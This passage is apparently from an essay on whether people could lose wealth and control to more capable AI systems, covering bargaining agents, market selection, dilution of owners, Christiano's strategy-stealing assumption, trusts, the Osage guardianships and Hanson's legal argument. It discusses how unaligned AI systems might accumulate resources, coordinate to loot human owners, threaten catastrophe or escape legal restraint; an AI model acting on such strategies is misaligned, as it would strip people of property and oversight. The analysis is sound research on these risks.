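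The comparison with AI is imperfect because an older investor's ability falls in absolute terms, whereas people who bargain with AI systems could be as able as ever but face better opponents. The older investor may also lose much of her money through unpaid bills and bad investments, without anyone outwitting her. AI could be easier to guard against in one way, because people can read about a new model's abilities in the news, while memory loss can keep people from noticing their own decline. But people who feel as capable as they did last year may not think to change how they bargain.

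The investors in Mazzonna and Peracchi's study lost money while they still formally controlled it. If they had handed their savings to a trustworthy adviser earlier, they would probably have kept more of their wealth but had less control over it. Legal guardianship involves a more extreme version of this trade-off.

### Advisers, disclosure and time to reconsider

A buyer whose agent is as capable as the seller's won't necessarily get an equal split, even though neither side can exploit a gap in capability. When Liang and Xu made each model bargain against a copy of itself, the buyer's share ranged from 38 per cent for OpenAI's flagship to 91 per cent for Alibaba's.

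Advice also helps only if people follow it. In *Choose Your Agent*, the same AI model could advise players, comment on their own proposals, or act for them. More players preferred the adviser (44 per cent) than the delegate (19 per cent), but groups gained significantly more than they did without AI only when the delegate was available. Players changed or ignored proposals from the adviser that would have made them more money. So an owner who keeps the final say may lose part of the benefit. Zhu, Thain and colleagues propose a compromise in which the delegate acts but its owner has a short time to veto the result.

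If both sides get their advisers from the same few companies, those companies may gain influence instead. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could favor one of two equally equipped rivals by deciding which positions its models will argue for. An adviser from the company that also supplies the seller's AI might bargain well in general but be slow to warn a customer about that company's products.

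In one shopping experiment, disclosing sponsorship did little to reduce an AI assistant's influence. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book and secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used a search engine that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent chose one, compared with 61.2 per cent when they used an AI assistant instructed to promote them. When the researchers warned people using the assistant and labelled the books "Sponsored", 55.5 per cent still chose one, which wasn't significantly lower, although the labels made people better at identifying the promoted books.

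Salvi and colleagues also let people change their minds. Participants could keep their book or take $1, and about a third kept the book. After learning which books the assistant had been promoting, they could choose again, and the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. But the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average than the rest, and most people had little to regret. The assistant had taken over much of the choice without leaving people noticeably less satisfied with their books. A right to cancel might matter more if sellers promoted the worst-value products.

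A cooling-off period, during which a buyer can cancel without penalty, should also work better the faster persuasion fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect had gone after several months, but they didn't measure how much remained after a week or two, which is closer to the time a buyer might have to cancel. Waiting also doesn't help a buyer whose mistake persists, because she won't return the item if she still believes it is worth $30.

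Limiting the speed and length of conversations has better experimental support, since such limits removed AI's advantage over coached debaters. A marketplace could impose similar limits on sales agents, but the agents would still be as persuasive as some of the best human debaters, and buyers would lose useful information along with the padding. For large purchases, an owner could add a spending limit that her bank enforces and her agent can't change. This would cap her absolute loss even if someone had persuaded both her and her agent.

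## How a share of wealth shrinks, and whether capable delegates can hold it

An owner who never overpays can still end up with a smaller share of all wealth if others invest better. Economists have discussed this since the 1950s, mostly favourably. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that businesses which happen to maximise their returns acquire the resources to expand, while the others lose theirs. Economists could then treat firms as rational even if few managers made the calculations. In 1964, Paul Cootner similarly expected the best stock market forecasters to accumulate wealth, which would give their forecasts more weight and bring prices closer to true values. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, call this the market selection hypothesis, which predicts that people who forecast badly will lose almost everything.

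### Two investors and a coin

In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) work through a market with two possible outcomes, which a biased coin can illustrate. Ada and Ben start with $50 each, and the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Ada knows this, but Ben thinks the coin is fair. Before each toss, they buy tickets that pay $1 on heads and tickets that pay $1 on tails. Each splits their money between heads and tails tickets in proportion to the probabilities they believe. This is the best plan for someone who values every doubling of wealth equally.

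Ada therefore puts $30 on heads and $20 on tails, while Ben puts $25 on each. Together they have spent $55 on heads and $45 on tails, so a heads ticket costs 55 cents and a tails ticket costs 45. If the coin lands heads, Ada has $54.55 and Ben has $45.45. If it lands tails, she has $44.44 and he has $55.56.

Heads multiplies the ratio of Ada's wealth to Ben's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio therefore rises on average by

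0.6 ln(1.2) + 0.4 ln(0.8) ≈ 0.0201

per toss. Ben is down to 1 per cent of all wealth when Ada has 99 times as much as he does. Since ln(99) is about 4.6, this takes about 228 tosses at the average rate.

Ben bets willingly and thinks he is getting bargains, because a tails ticket costs 45 cents and he believes it is worth 50. Luck can also hide the decline in his share of the wealth. After 228 tosses, he still has about a 6 per cent chance of being richer than Ada.

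The figure of 0.0201 is the relative entropy of Ben's belief, a standard measure of how far a belief is from the true probabilities. It grows roughly with the square of the error, so a small error shrinks his share very slowly. If Ben thought the chance of heads was 59 per cent, his share would take about 22,000 tosses to fall to 1 per cent. At one toss a day, that is about 61 years, compared with seven and a half months for his original mistake. A small capability gap might therefore make little difference within a lifetime, unless AI systems caused the rounds to happen much faster.

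Ben can also make up for bad forecasts by being thrifty. Blume and Easley give each investor a survival index,

ln β − *I*,

where β is the investor's discount factor, which measures patience, and *I* is the relative entropy of their belief. Anyone whose index is lower than somebody else's ends up with almost nothing. In the coin example, an investor spends the fraction 1 − β of their wealth on themselves each round. If Ada spends 5 per cent, Ben can keep up with her by spending about 3.1 per cent. But he would find this much harder against an AI system that never needed to buy food or pay for a holiday.

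### When the better forecaster doesn't win

Ben's decline depends on complete markets, in which people can trade on every event that could affect them. *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed that who survives in such markets in the long run depends only on patience and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk.

Real markets are incomplete because nobody can insure against every possible event or buy shares in a company that doesn't exist yet. Blume and Easley found that an investor with worse beliefs can win in such markets. In one of their examples, the investor is so optimistic that he saves far too much, and his extra saving more than makes up for his poor investments. *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2006) shows that investors with wrong beliefs can survive even if they are also less patient than investors with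 correct beliefs.

Blume and Easley assume that the total supply of goods stays within fixed limits, and warn that their conclusions may fail if it grows too quickly. In *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses*, Muraviev (2011) found that in a growing economy, the investor whose adjusted risk aversion is lower survives in the long run. If AI makes the economy grow much faster, cautious owners could lose their share even to rivals who forecast no better.

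Skill at making money may not determine which companies survive. In a model by Dutta and Radner that Blume and Easley describe, firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost certainly fail eventually, while firms that follow other rules have a chance of lasting forever. Investors are willing to fund the survivors, so after a long time hardly any of the remaining firms are profit maximisers.

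More recent work hasn't settled how widely the hypothesis holds. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), whether less rational traders persist depends on how they and more rational traders affect each other, and on the different frictions the two groups face. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) notes that very few studies examine competition between people who learn in different ways. It also counts an investor as surviving if her share of the market stays above some fixed positive level. By this standard, Ben would survive if his share fell from half of all wealth to 1 per cent and stayed there.

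Limits on trade could protect somebody like Ben. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, argue that when two people bet because they disagree about the odds, the fact that both agreed is poor evidence that the bet is good for both. In their example, one person thinks an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening and the other thinks 40 per cent. In a free market, each arranges to have 0.6 units of goods if the outcome they think more likely happens and 0.4 if it doesn't. If the true probability is between about 45 and 55 per cent, both would do better with a certain 0.5. Blume and colleagues therefore consider borrowing limits and transaction costs, which restrict such bets but also hinder people who trade to insure themselves.

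### Why landowners lost their place

Market selection explains how one investor can fall behind another. In 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge made a broader argument about what happens to a whole class of owners when the economy changes. He was responding to the idea that people will keep control of an AI economy because they own its capital and can live off the returns, as landlords live off rent.

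Europe's landed aristocrats seemed to be in this position before the Industrial Revolution. They owned most of the capital and dominated politics, and the new industries needed enormous investment in factories, canals and railways. But within a century or two the aristocrats had become a minor force at best. In some countries revolutionaries took their estates, but Millidge points out that aristocrats lost their dominance in many peaceful countries too.

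He gives five reasons why owning capital didn't save them. One is that the form of capital changed, because factories produced higher returns than farmland and their owners could keep building more. An industrialist could start with a small loan and one mill and end up richer than a duke. In an AI economy, the equivalent of the mill might be computing power or the AI systems themselves.

Landowners could in theory have sold their fields and bought a share of the whole economy, but this was difficult because most of the growth came in a few new sectors and in new companies. An owner who spread her money across established businesses would have missed that growth.

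Millidge's third reason is that owners can't charge each user of their capital the most that user would pay. Suppose three AI-run firms would pay up to $10, $8 and $6 to rent the same kind of machine. An owner who knew each firm's limit could collect $24. If she doesn't know which firm is which, she has to set a single price, and her best choice is $6, which brings in $18. The firms keep the other $6, a quarter of the total. Feudal landlords had little of this problem, because they knew roughly what a field would yield and could set the rent to match. They were much worse at guessing what a factory on the same field would earn.

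He also argues that rapid growth dilutes the original owners' capital, because newcomers create and keep some of the new wealth. Finally, owners have little power over the managers who run their businesses.

Inferior ability explains only part of why the aristocrats' share of wealth shrank. An earl who had managed farms for thirty years may have been as clever as any industrialist, but his knowledge was about farming. Industrialists were also scarce and had plenty of landowners to rent from, so they could keep most of the gains. Some aristocrats became industrialists and did very well.

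One reader objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that today's rich dukes are a small remnant. Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles in the eighteenth century, and most of their descendants don't live off land. Both may be right, because they are talking about different kinds of loss. A family can keep its house and paintings and have far better medicine than its ancestors, while its share of the country's wealth falls to almost nothing. Millidge expects people to become much richer in the AI economy even as their share shrinks.

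### How fast a small leak works

Millidge argues that owners must capture all new value to keep their share. If 1 per cent of it leaks to AI systems in each round of investment, he says, the human share will shrink geometrically. How quickly it shrinks depends on what the 1 per cent is a percentage of.

If people lose 1 per cent of their total wealth each round, their share after *n* rounds is 0.99 to the power *n*, and it halves in 69 rounds. But what people lose to newcomers normally comes out of returns. Suppose the economy grows by 10 per cent a round and people lose only 1 per cent of their returns. Their wealth then grows by 9.9 per cent, so their share is multiplied by 1.099/1.1 each round and takes about 762 rounds to halve.

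| What people lose each round | Growth per round | Rounds until their share halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of their wealth | Any | 69 |
| 1% of their returns | 10% | 762 |
| 1% of their returns | 100% | 138 |
| 50% of their returns | 10% | 15 |

If the economy grows by 10 per cent a round, human wealth keeps growing under both kinds of 1 per cent leak. After 69 rounds of the faster leak, people have half of an economy that is more than 700 times as large, so they are about 360 times as rich as when they started.

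The table supports Millidge's claim that faster growth makes dilution worse, since a 1 per cent leak from returns halves the share in 138 rounds if the economy doubles each round. His claim that any leak will soon dilute the original owners almost completely is too strong, because 762 rounds could be a very long time. But he thinks established owners in practice keep less than half of the new value. With a leak of 50 per cent, people's share would halve in 15 rounds while their wealth roughly doubled.

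The calculation also assumes that wealth never flows back to people. If people lost 1 per cent of their wealth to AI systems each round, but recovered 1 per cent of the AI systems' wealth through taxes or sales, their share would settle at 50 per cent instead of falling towards zero. If they recovered 4 per cent, it would settle at 80 per cent.

Wealth can pass to AI systems only if they can own property, or at least keep control of money that somebody else legally owns. The law doesn't currently recognise AI systems as owners. Until it does, whatever the original owners lose will mostly go to other people, such as the founders of AI companies, as it did in the Industrial Revolution. An individual saver's share might collapse whether the gains go to people or to AI systems, but humanity's share would fall only if AI systems kept some of them.

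Competition between copies of the same AI system would limit how much the copies could keep, just as it could hold down agency rents, unless they coordinated or had an advantage that owners couldn't get elsewhere.

### Shareholders and managers

Shareholders can lose some control over a company to its managers without losing wealth. Millidge points out that managers think about one company all day, while an investor may own pieces of hundreds and know little about how any of them works. He thinks ownership usually gives investors just enough power to prevent the worst abuses.

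Small shareholders also have little reason to investigate. Suppose a $100,000 inquiry into a company's management would raise the company's value by $10 million. An investor who owns 0.01 per cent of the company would gain only $1,000, so she won't pay for the inquiry, even though the shareholders together would gain a net $9.9 million. This is Aghion and Tirole's problem of co-ownership, and she faces it with every company in her portfolio.

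Managers could also use this freedom to take wealth. They might pay themselves large salaries in place of dividends, or sell the company too cheaply to a buyer they partly own. Courts protect small shareholders against many such tricks, but someone has to notice and prove them. Millidge expects this to get harder when AI systems run companies, because they could work faster than their human overseers, coordinate better with one another, and operate in new industries that investors barely understand.

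AI could also help the shareholders. If an AI system could do the same inquiry for $500, the investor with 0.01 per cent would gain even if she paid for all of it herself. She wouldn't have to understand the company, but she would need an investigator that was about as capable as the managers and actually acted in her interest.

### Copying a rival's strategy

An owner with an investigator like that might not need to match her rivals' abilities. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) sets out the conditions under which people could keep their share of influence over the future by copying whatever their rivals did. Christiano starts from a world in which people control 99 per cent of resources and unaligned AI systems control 1 per cent, then borrows an argument from Jessica Taylor. If the people divide into 99 groups, each with 1 per cent of resources, and every group can acquire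 influence as effectively as the AI systems can, there are a hundred equal competitors. By symmetry, each should expect to end up with 1 per cent of the influence, so people should keep their 99 per cent.

The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent one that gains them about as much flexible influence. Christiano says "flexible" because people don't yet know what they want in the long run, so they need influence they can use later. Money is one example, and an aligned AI system can make exactly the same investments as an unaligned one, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead".

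In the coin market, this would mean Ben getting a forecaster as good as Ada's. They would then make the same bets, and the ratio of their wealth would stop changing. Even with a slightly worse forecaster, one that put the chance of heads at 59 per cent, he would lose ground about a hundred times more slowly than he did on his own.

One reply to Millidge applies the same reasoning to the aristocrats. If a group of landowners had held a tenth of all capital, and a tenth of the industrialists and workers had been completely devoted to making them richer, the landowners would probably have kept their tenth. Real industrialists worked for themselves, whereas aligned AI systems would work for their owners, who could therefore move their wealth into new forms of capital without understanding them.

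### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might learn to build capable AI systems without learning to align them. If every very capable system wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips. Similarly, if it is easier to build an effective company or government around some goals than around others, those goals will gain influence. Christiano is less worried about this because he thinks institutions are still considerably weaker than people in the relevant sense.

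Several of the other problems arise because people are fragile and changeable. An AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips could threaten to release a plague, and people might have no equivalent threat to make. If an aligned system's goal is to do whatever its owner wants, a rival can defeat it by changing what she wants. She could protect herself by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but she may not be willing to live like that. Some ideas may also spread more easily than others, which gives an advantage to anyone who holds them.

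Values also change from one generation to the next. Christiano thinks this is the most obvious way strategy-stealing has failed, since a sixteenth-century noble with very particular wishes for the future had no good way to make his descendants share them. This doesn't trouble Christiano much, partly because he thinks later generations may well be wiser.

Christiano has no firm view on how serious a problem bargaining is, but can imagine it being very important. Suppose 1 per cent of a population threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The other 99 per cent can't copy this threat, because they would lose far more if they had to carry it out. He is less concerned about recklessness, where somebody who doesn't mind risking a catastrophe can use dangerous but productive methods that careful people avoid.

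AI systems may also cooperate more easily, because their goals may be simple enough to write down and combine. A few of them could then form one very efficient coalition while people struggled to form 99 equally good ones. But Christiano thinks people already have reasonable ways to work together when they all want flexible influence. He also mentions that our civilisation might be a simulation, though he sees no particular reason this would prevent copying.

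The eleventh problem is that people want things other than influence over the distant future. If AI systems with 1 per cent of resources spent everything on influence, and people spent a tenth of theirs on it, the AI systems would account for about 9 per cent of all spending on influence. This resembles Ben's difficulty with a thriftier rival. Christiano treats it as a one-time advantage for the AI systems, and thinks a human majority could win some of it back, for example by taxing savings.

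In the comments he added that people might also give their resources to an unaligned AI system because it seemed like a good idea at the time. This failure is closer to the rest of the case for loss of control through inferiority.

Wei Dai, who suggested some of the problems on the list, thought that human mistakes were a more basic difficulty. An AI system that defers to its owner will carry out her bad ideas along with her good ones, while an unaligned rival has no owner to hold it back. If she can understand only simple plans, her system can't copy a rival's complicated one. Christiano replied that she needn't choose the plan. She could ask the system to make her money and to make sure that she remained in control of it. This works only if the system understands what she means by remaining in control better than she could explain it, so it depends heavily on alignment.

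Another reader wondered how people would ever get to Christiano's starting point. The reader agreed that people who had solved alignment and owned 99 per cent of everything would probably keep it. But the reader was more worried that people would deploy unaligned systems widely before solving alignment, and that those systems might soon hold most of the resources.

Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to use as a starting point. He also notes that a large majority can simply stop a minority from doing something harmful, which is easier than copying it. But both options require people to act together to some extent. If a few companies own the best AI systems and everyone else has to use weaker ones, most people will be in the position of the Project Deal participants whose agents got worse prices. Most people might then lose much of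 what they had, even if humanity as a whole kept its 99 per cent.

### What an index fund can and can't do

Ben could have kept his half of the wealth indefinitely without hiring a forecaster or learning anything about the coin. Suppose he stops trusting his own judgement and divides his money in proportion to the ticket prices. Only Ada's opinion then affects the prices, so heads costs 60 cents. Ben puts $30 on heads and $20 on tails, and gets back exactly $50 however the coin lands.

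An index fund does much the same with shares. It holds each company in proportion to its market value, so its investors get the average return without picking winners. This is probably the cheapest protection a less capable owner has against better forecasters. Ben's losses in the coin market came from acting on his own opinion. Blume and Easley ruled out learning so that they could study such losses in isolation.

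But the fund can only buy what is for sale. Millidge notes that the best-known index funds follow large established companies, while much of the growth in a changing economy comes from start-ups. Most start-ups are hard for outsiders to invest in, and founders who need little capital can keep most of the shares. AI could make this more common if it allowed a company to run with only a few people and some rented computers.

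Suppose that listed companies make up 90 per cent of all business wealth and grow by 5 per cent a year, while private companies make up the rest and grow by 20 per cent. People who together own every listed company would see their share fall from 90 to 45 per cent in about 18 years, though their wealth would be 2.4 times as large. If the private companies then joined the stock market, the index fund would have to buy them at prices that already reflected their growth. Its investors' share would stop falling, but they wouldn't recover what they had lost.

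Spending can also shrink an owner's share. If an index investor's holdings grow by 10 per cent a year, but she withdraws 4 per cent of each year's starting value to live on while other owners reinvest everything, her share halves in about 19 years. A person who has lost her job to an AI system may have no other income and so be unable to live as thriftily as Ben would have to.

An index fund also doesn't give her control over the companies it holds. She owns a tiny piece of each, and the fund's managers usually cast the votes.

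### Capital after human-level AI

People who expect AI systems to replace most human work disagree about whether today's owners of capital would gain or lose power. Millidge expects newcomers to dilute the owners' share of wealth. Others expect capital to matter more than ever, and worry that its current owners will keep their advantage permanently.

They argue that it is surprisingly hard to buy talent today. A rich investor often can't tell which engineers are exceptional, and the exceptional ones may prefer to work on their own ideas. But if one AI system were a brilliant engineer, its developer could make as many copies as customers would pay for. The investor could then start a hundred companies without having to find founders for them. Old money lost to new money in the Industrial Revolution partly because industrialists were scarce. If anyone with enough money could hire the equivalent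 of an industrialist, new money would lose that advantage.

The disagreement therefore depends on whom the AI systems work for. If they work for whoever pays, existing capital buys more and its owners become richer relative to everyone else. If they keep some of what they earn, the owners' share of wealth gradually shrinks, as Millidge describes. Most people do not do well in either case, because they own little capital and their bargaining power has come mainly from their work.

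Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways of giving these people an income after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that could take over many jobs, including physical ones. They rank the proposals by how much control over capital each gives people. Philanthropy gives the least, since people could only hope that the owners of the robots kept giving. A universal basic income pays everyone cash, but their only control is their vote for the politicians who tax and regulate the owners. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares, so it can also influence companies as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever the companies move. Universal basic capital gives the shares to individuals, who can vote them directly.

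Trammell and Ho don't treat this order as exact. A democratic state that used its fund's votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than they would have as millions of separate shareholders. A fund would also solve two of the problems small owners face. It could be large enough to invest in private companies that individuals can't reach, and it could supervise managers on everyone's behalf.

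They also ask why a government should hand out capital rather than cash, which people could use to buy shares if they wanted to. One possible reason is that people might save too little or invest badly, perhaps because they are used to a world where they can always work. Another is that widely spread ownership might protect everyone from a few very rich owners with armies of drones, so a person who sold her shares would also be putting her neighbours at risk. The state might also be able to manage investments more cheaply than individuals.

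Some versions of universal basic capital would stop people from selling their shares. This would protect a bad investor's wealth by taking away some of her control over it, since she could no longer put it to other uses.

The strongest form of control that Trammell and Ho consider is a kill switch. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment, fitted with a device that let her redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. They admit that this might sound cartoonish, and that devices for destroying critical infrastructure could be immensely dangerous. They compare it to a strike, in which workers put pressure on an employer by withholding their labour. A less capable owner could use the switch without understanding how the equipment worked or judging its managers' plans, because she would only have to notice that her payments had stopped. But if the equipment also supplied her electricity, she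 might hesitate to use the switch.

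## Why the more capable might respect the property of the less capable

An index fund protects its investors only as long as other people honour their shares. Bargaining and investing both happen under rules that stop the strong from taking what they want. An AI system that made much better decisions than people might also be much better at evading those rules or getting them changed.

### Creatures too weak to resist

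The philosopher David Hume thought that property depends on a rough balance of power. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined rational creatures living among people but so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought we would have a duty of humanity to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and they would have no right to property. They would keep their possessions only by our permission, and would have to give up anything we wanted.

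This follows from Hume's view of what justice is for. Rules of property are useful because goods are scarce, people are fairly selfish, and most of us gain if we leave each other's things alone. He thought the rules lapse where they are useless. Nobody needs to own the air, and the survivors of a shipwreck may grab whatever keeps them afloat. The strong would likewise gain nothing by restraining themselves towards creatures that could never retaliate. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the passage controversial and reads it as making rough equality of power a condition of justice.

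A century earlier, Thomas Hobbes had argued in *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind* (1651) that people are roughly equal. The weakest can kill the strongest by plotting secretly or by joining with others, and he thought people were even more equal in mental ability. Without a government that everybody feared, a farmer would keep his land only as long as he could defend it. Since nobody was strong enough to feel safe, everyone had a reason to accept such a government.

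Hume and Hobbes both suggest that people respect one another's property partly because they can hurt one another. People can still hurt AI companies and switch off their systems. If the systems became so capable that people could no longer do either, Hume's argument implies that people could rely only on the systems' kindness, and Hobbes's implies that the systems would have little reason to accept a government that also protected people.

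Hume's own examples are less bleak than his theory. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity. But he also wrote that men in many nations kept women from owning anything, that they could do so only while united, and that women were commonly able to break up the alliance, which he attributed to their charm. Whatever the reason, a weaker group can gain rights if the stronger group doesn't stay united.

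### Owners who can't defend themselves

A newborn who owns a block of flats can't collect the rent or threaten anybody, but she may well still own it when she is thirty. Many frail retirees and adults with severe disabilities also own things they couldn't defend. These cases are a problem for Hume's view that beings too weak to resist us could not own property.

A child's property is usually held in a trust. A trustee manages it for her and has a legal duty, called a fiduciary duty, to put her interests ahead of his own. He has to keep her money separate from his, invest it prudently and keep accounts. If he doesn't, an adult can sue on her behalf, and a court can replace him and make him repay her.

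Some of these rules are deliberately crude. A trustee generally may not buy the trust's property for himself, even at a fair price, unless the trust document or a court allows it. If he buys the flats for $2 million, the child can usually have the sale cancelled without proving that they were worth more, so the judge doesn't need to know as much about property as the trustee does. A court could likewise forbid an AI trustee to move a child's money into anything its developer owns, and could check compliance without following the system's reasoning. The rule would do much less to stop a trustee from choosing, among a dozen respectable investments, the ones that suited him.

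When an adult can no longer manage her affairs, a court can appoint a guardian. Courts commonly require the guardian to list the adult's property, account for it regularly and post a bond, under which an insurer repays her if the guardian steals. The insurer has its own money at stake and employs people who understand fraud, so she gets a capable ally without having to find one. Retirees are also protected because they vote and because younger people expect to retire one day.

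Hume could reply that the child still depends, indirectly, on the permission of the strong. The trustee behaves because judges and police officers are stronger than he is. But unlike Hume's creatures, the child doesn't face a single group of masters, because some of the strong earn their living by restraining the others. Hume could also point out that children grow up and that most people have relatives who would avenge them. That explanation works less well for a person with a lifelong disability who has outlived her family, though anyone might be disabled in an accident and want the same protection.

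### The Osage guardianships

Guardians and courts greatly harmed the Osage Nation of Oklahoma in the 1920s. When the United States divided the tribe's reservation into private plots in 1906, Osage leaders insisted that the tribe keep joint ownership of the oil and gas underneath. Each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll received a headright, an equal share of the income. In 1923 the tribe took in more than $30 million, and by 1925 one headright paid about $13,000 a year, several times what most American families lived on.

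Many Osage adults couldn't spend this money freely. County courts appointed guardians, mostly white businessmen, lawyers and ranchers, for those the courts considered incompetent. In practice the courts judged competence largely by ancestry. People with only Osage ancestors nearly always had a guardian, while people of mixed descent rarely did. In 1921 Congress also limited adults without a certificate of competency to $1,000 of it every three months.

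The guardians were supposed to protect their wards. But a guardian who owned a shop could sell his ward goods at several times their value, and a lawyer could charge the ward for work she didn't need. The judges who oversaw the guardians gave the positions to friends and supporters. A government study estimated that guardians had stolen at least $8 million from their wards' accounts before 1925. The bankers and shopkeepers who might have noticed the theft were often profiting too.

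Some people killed for headrights. Restricted Osages couldn't sell them but could leave them to their heirs, so a man who married into an Osage family could end up with several if his wife and her relatives died before him. The rancher William Hale had relatives of an Osage woman, Mollie Burkhart, murdered with the help of her husband, Hale's nephew. Both men went to prison. In 1925 Congress stopped people without Indian ancestry from inheriting headrights from Osages who were at least half Indian, which removed much of the motive.

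A capability gap doesn't explain these losses, since the Osages had been shrewd enough to keep their oil when the government divided their land. Their guardians had power over them because the law classed them as incompetent and the guardians' friends ran the local courts. Fiduciary duties offer little protection if the people who enforce them share in the profits.

The tribe still owns the oil and gas. In 2011, when nearly everyone the guardians had robbed was dead, the federal government agreed to pay $380 million to settle claims that it had mismanaged the tribe's trust funds.

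### Humanity in retirement

Hanson, who doubts that smarter agents cause more trouble, thinks that economic reasons protect weak owners, not just compassion. In *Retiring Humans*, he describes a talk to about 70 retired people, many of whom thought that only empathy stopped everybody else from killing them and taking their things.

Hanson gives one reason in *The Age of Em*, his book about a future economy run by "ems", software copies of human brains. Robbing all retirees would threaten the legal, financial and political system that everyone else relies on. If a country confiscated the savings of everyone over 80, 79-year-olds would immediately move their money abroad, and 40-year-olds would start to worry about their pensions.

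Hanson thinks we should care more about law than about AI systems' values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A sensible retiree would look for low prices, people she liked and a low risk of robbery, and would give little weight to surveys of the inhabitants' values. If robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to people, people could live comfortably on their investments in a world they barely understood.

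*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that Hanson's argument understates the importance of shared values. Being able to trade with the rest of the world is good, but it would be far better if the rest of the world wanted above all to please you. Hanson's argument is still useful if nobody knows how to make AI systems want this, because it only requires them to want a working legal system.

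The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Hanson is wrong to call people "marginalized" in this future. In his criticism of the book for Econlib (2016), he argues that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's assets, they would be fabulously wealthy and "ultimately in charge", even if none of them ever ran a company. He assumes that ownership brings control, but the owner of an index fund may have very little say in what the companies in it do.

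*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* explains why the strong might keep to Hanson's bargain even if they are neither human nor kind. It treats law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being robbed. Anyone who wants to rob a weak minority must persuade most of the powerful to break this promise at once. Each person he approaches might report him, and risks punishment for staying silent. Even if he succeeds, he has shown everyone that the majority can rob a minority, and some of his allies will wonder whether they are next.

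A simple calculation suggests how much protection the fear of being next provides. Suppose people own a fraction *h* of all wealth and AI systems take it all, each gaining in proportion to what it already has. Each system's wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). But each now has a probability *p* of losing everything in a later round of looting. On average, looting pays only if

(1 − *p*)/(1 − *h*) > 1,

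which is true when *p* is less than *h*. If people own 5 per cent of all wealth, a system with $95 million would end up with $100 million, and a 6 per cent risk of losing it all should put it off. If people own 90 per cent, a system with $10 million would also end up with $100 million, and only a risk above 90 per cent should put it off. The calculation leaves out the cost of fighting, the damage to the economy and whatever the looters later take from one another. But it suggests that Hanson's argument protects a small human fortune much better than the enormous one that Caplan has in mind.

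Retirees today own a lot and are fairly safe, but that may be partly because they have children and everyone else expects to grow old. Hanson acknowledges that ems wouldn't expect to become human, but he thinks it helps that retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways to people. But ordinary AI systems might not retire at all.

The protection would also have to last a long time as the more capable experience it. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that ems would typically run at 1,000 times human speed and that their era might last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years.

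A reader of *Retiring Humans* objected that robots could easily coordinate against people because the two groups are so clearly different. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* treats this as a serious danger. When the line between the groups is clear, each looter can guess that the others will join in, so nobody has to risk organising a plot. The looters also have less reason to fear that they will go on to rob one another. The paper proposes keeping the line blurred, with many kinds of AI system, mixtures of human and machine, and plenty of trade and friendship between the groups. It warns especially against separate laws for the two groups.

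Sharing a legal system with white Oklahomans didn't protect the Osages from being plundered by their guardians, because the system treated people with Osage ancestors as a separate class. White property owners could let the plunder happen and feel no less secure in their own farms and bank accounts.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Hanson's argument assumes that the institutions that protect property today will keep protecting it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this, because they think institutions have served people largely as a result of depending on human work. They suggest that this dependence may matter more than deliberate pressure such as votes, strikes and boycotts, but is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

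People earn money because the economy needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that workers have received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. A farmer grows coffee for a stranger because the stranger has wages to spend. If AI systems did the work, people would no longer have those wages, and companies would lose this reason to make what people want.

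In culture, they argue, ideas spread because people repeat them, whether or not the ideas do people any good. But an ideology that killed or ruined all its followers would soon have none left, which has limited how destructive an idea could become. If AI systems also wrote, repeated and acted on ideas, an idea could keep spreading even as it harmed the people who believed it.

In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and unrelated models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This is a small early example of AI systems helping to preserve a cultural pattern. The harm was slight. People spread the posts because they enjoyed them, so the case doesn't show that a pattern can survive without human interest.

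The state needs people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep his police officers content, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could replace much of this workforce and also predict and break up protests, so a government would have less to fear from ignoring its citizens. AI-drafted laws might also become so complicated that people couldn't use them without AI help, or tell whether anyone had violated the rights they still had.

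Governments regulate companies and voters choose governments, which might help these institutions correct one another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread problems between them. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence public attitudes and the law. Companies that profit from replacing workers could likewise fund campaigns to make the practice legal and respectable, then use the profits from replacing more workers to fund further campaigns.

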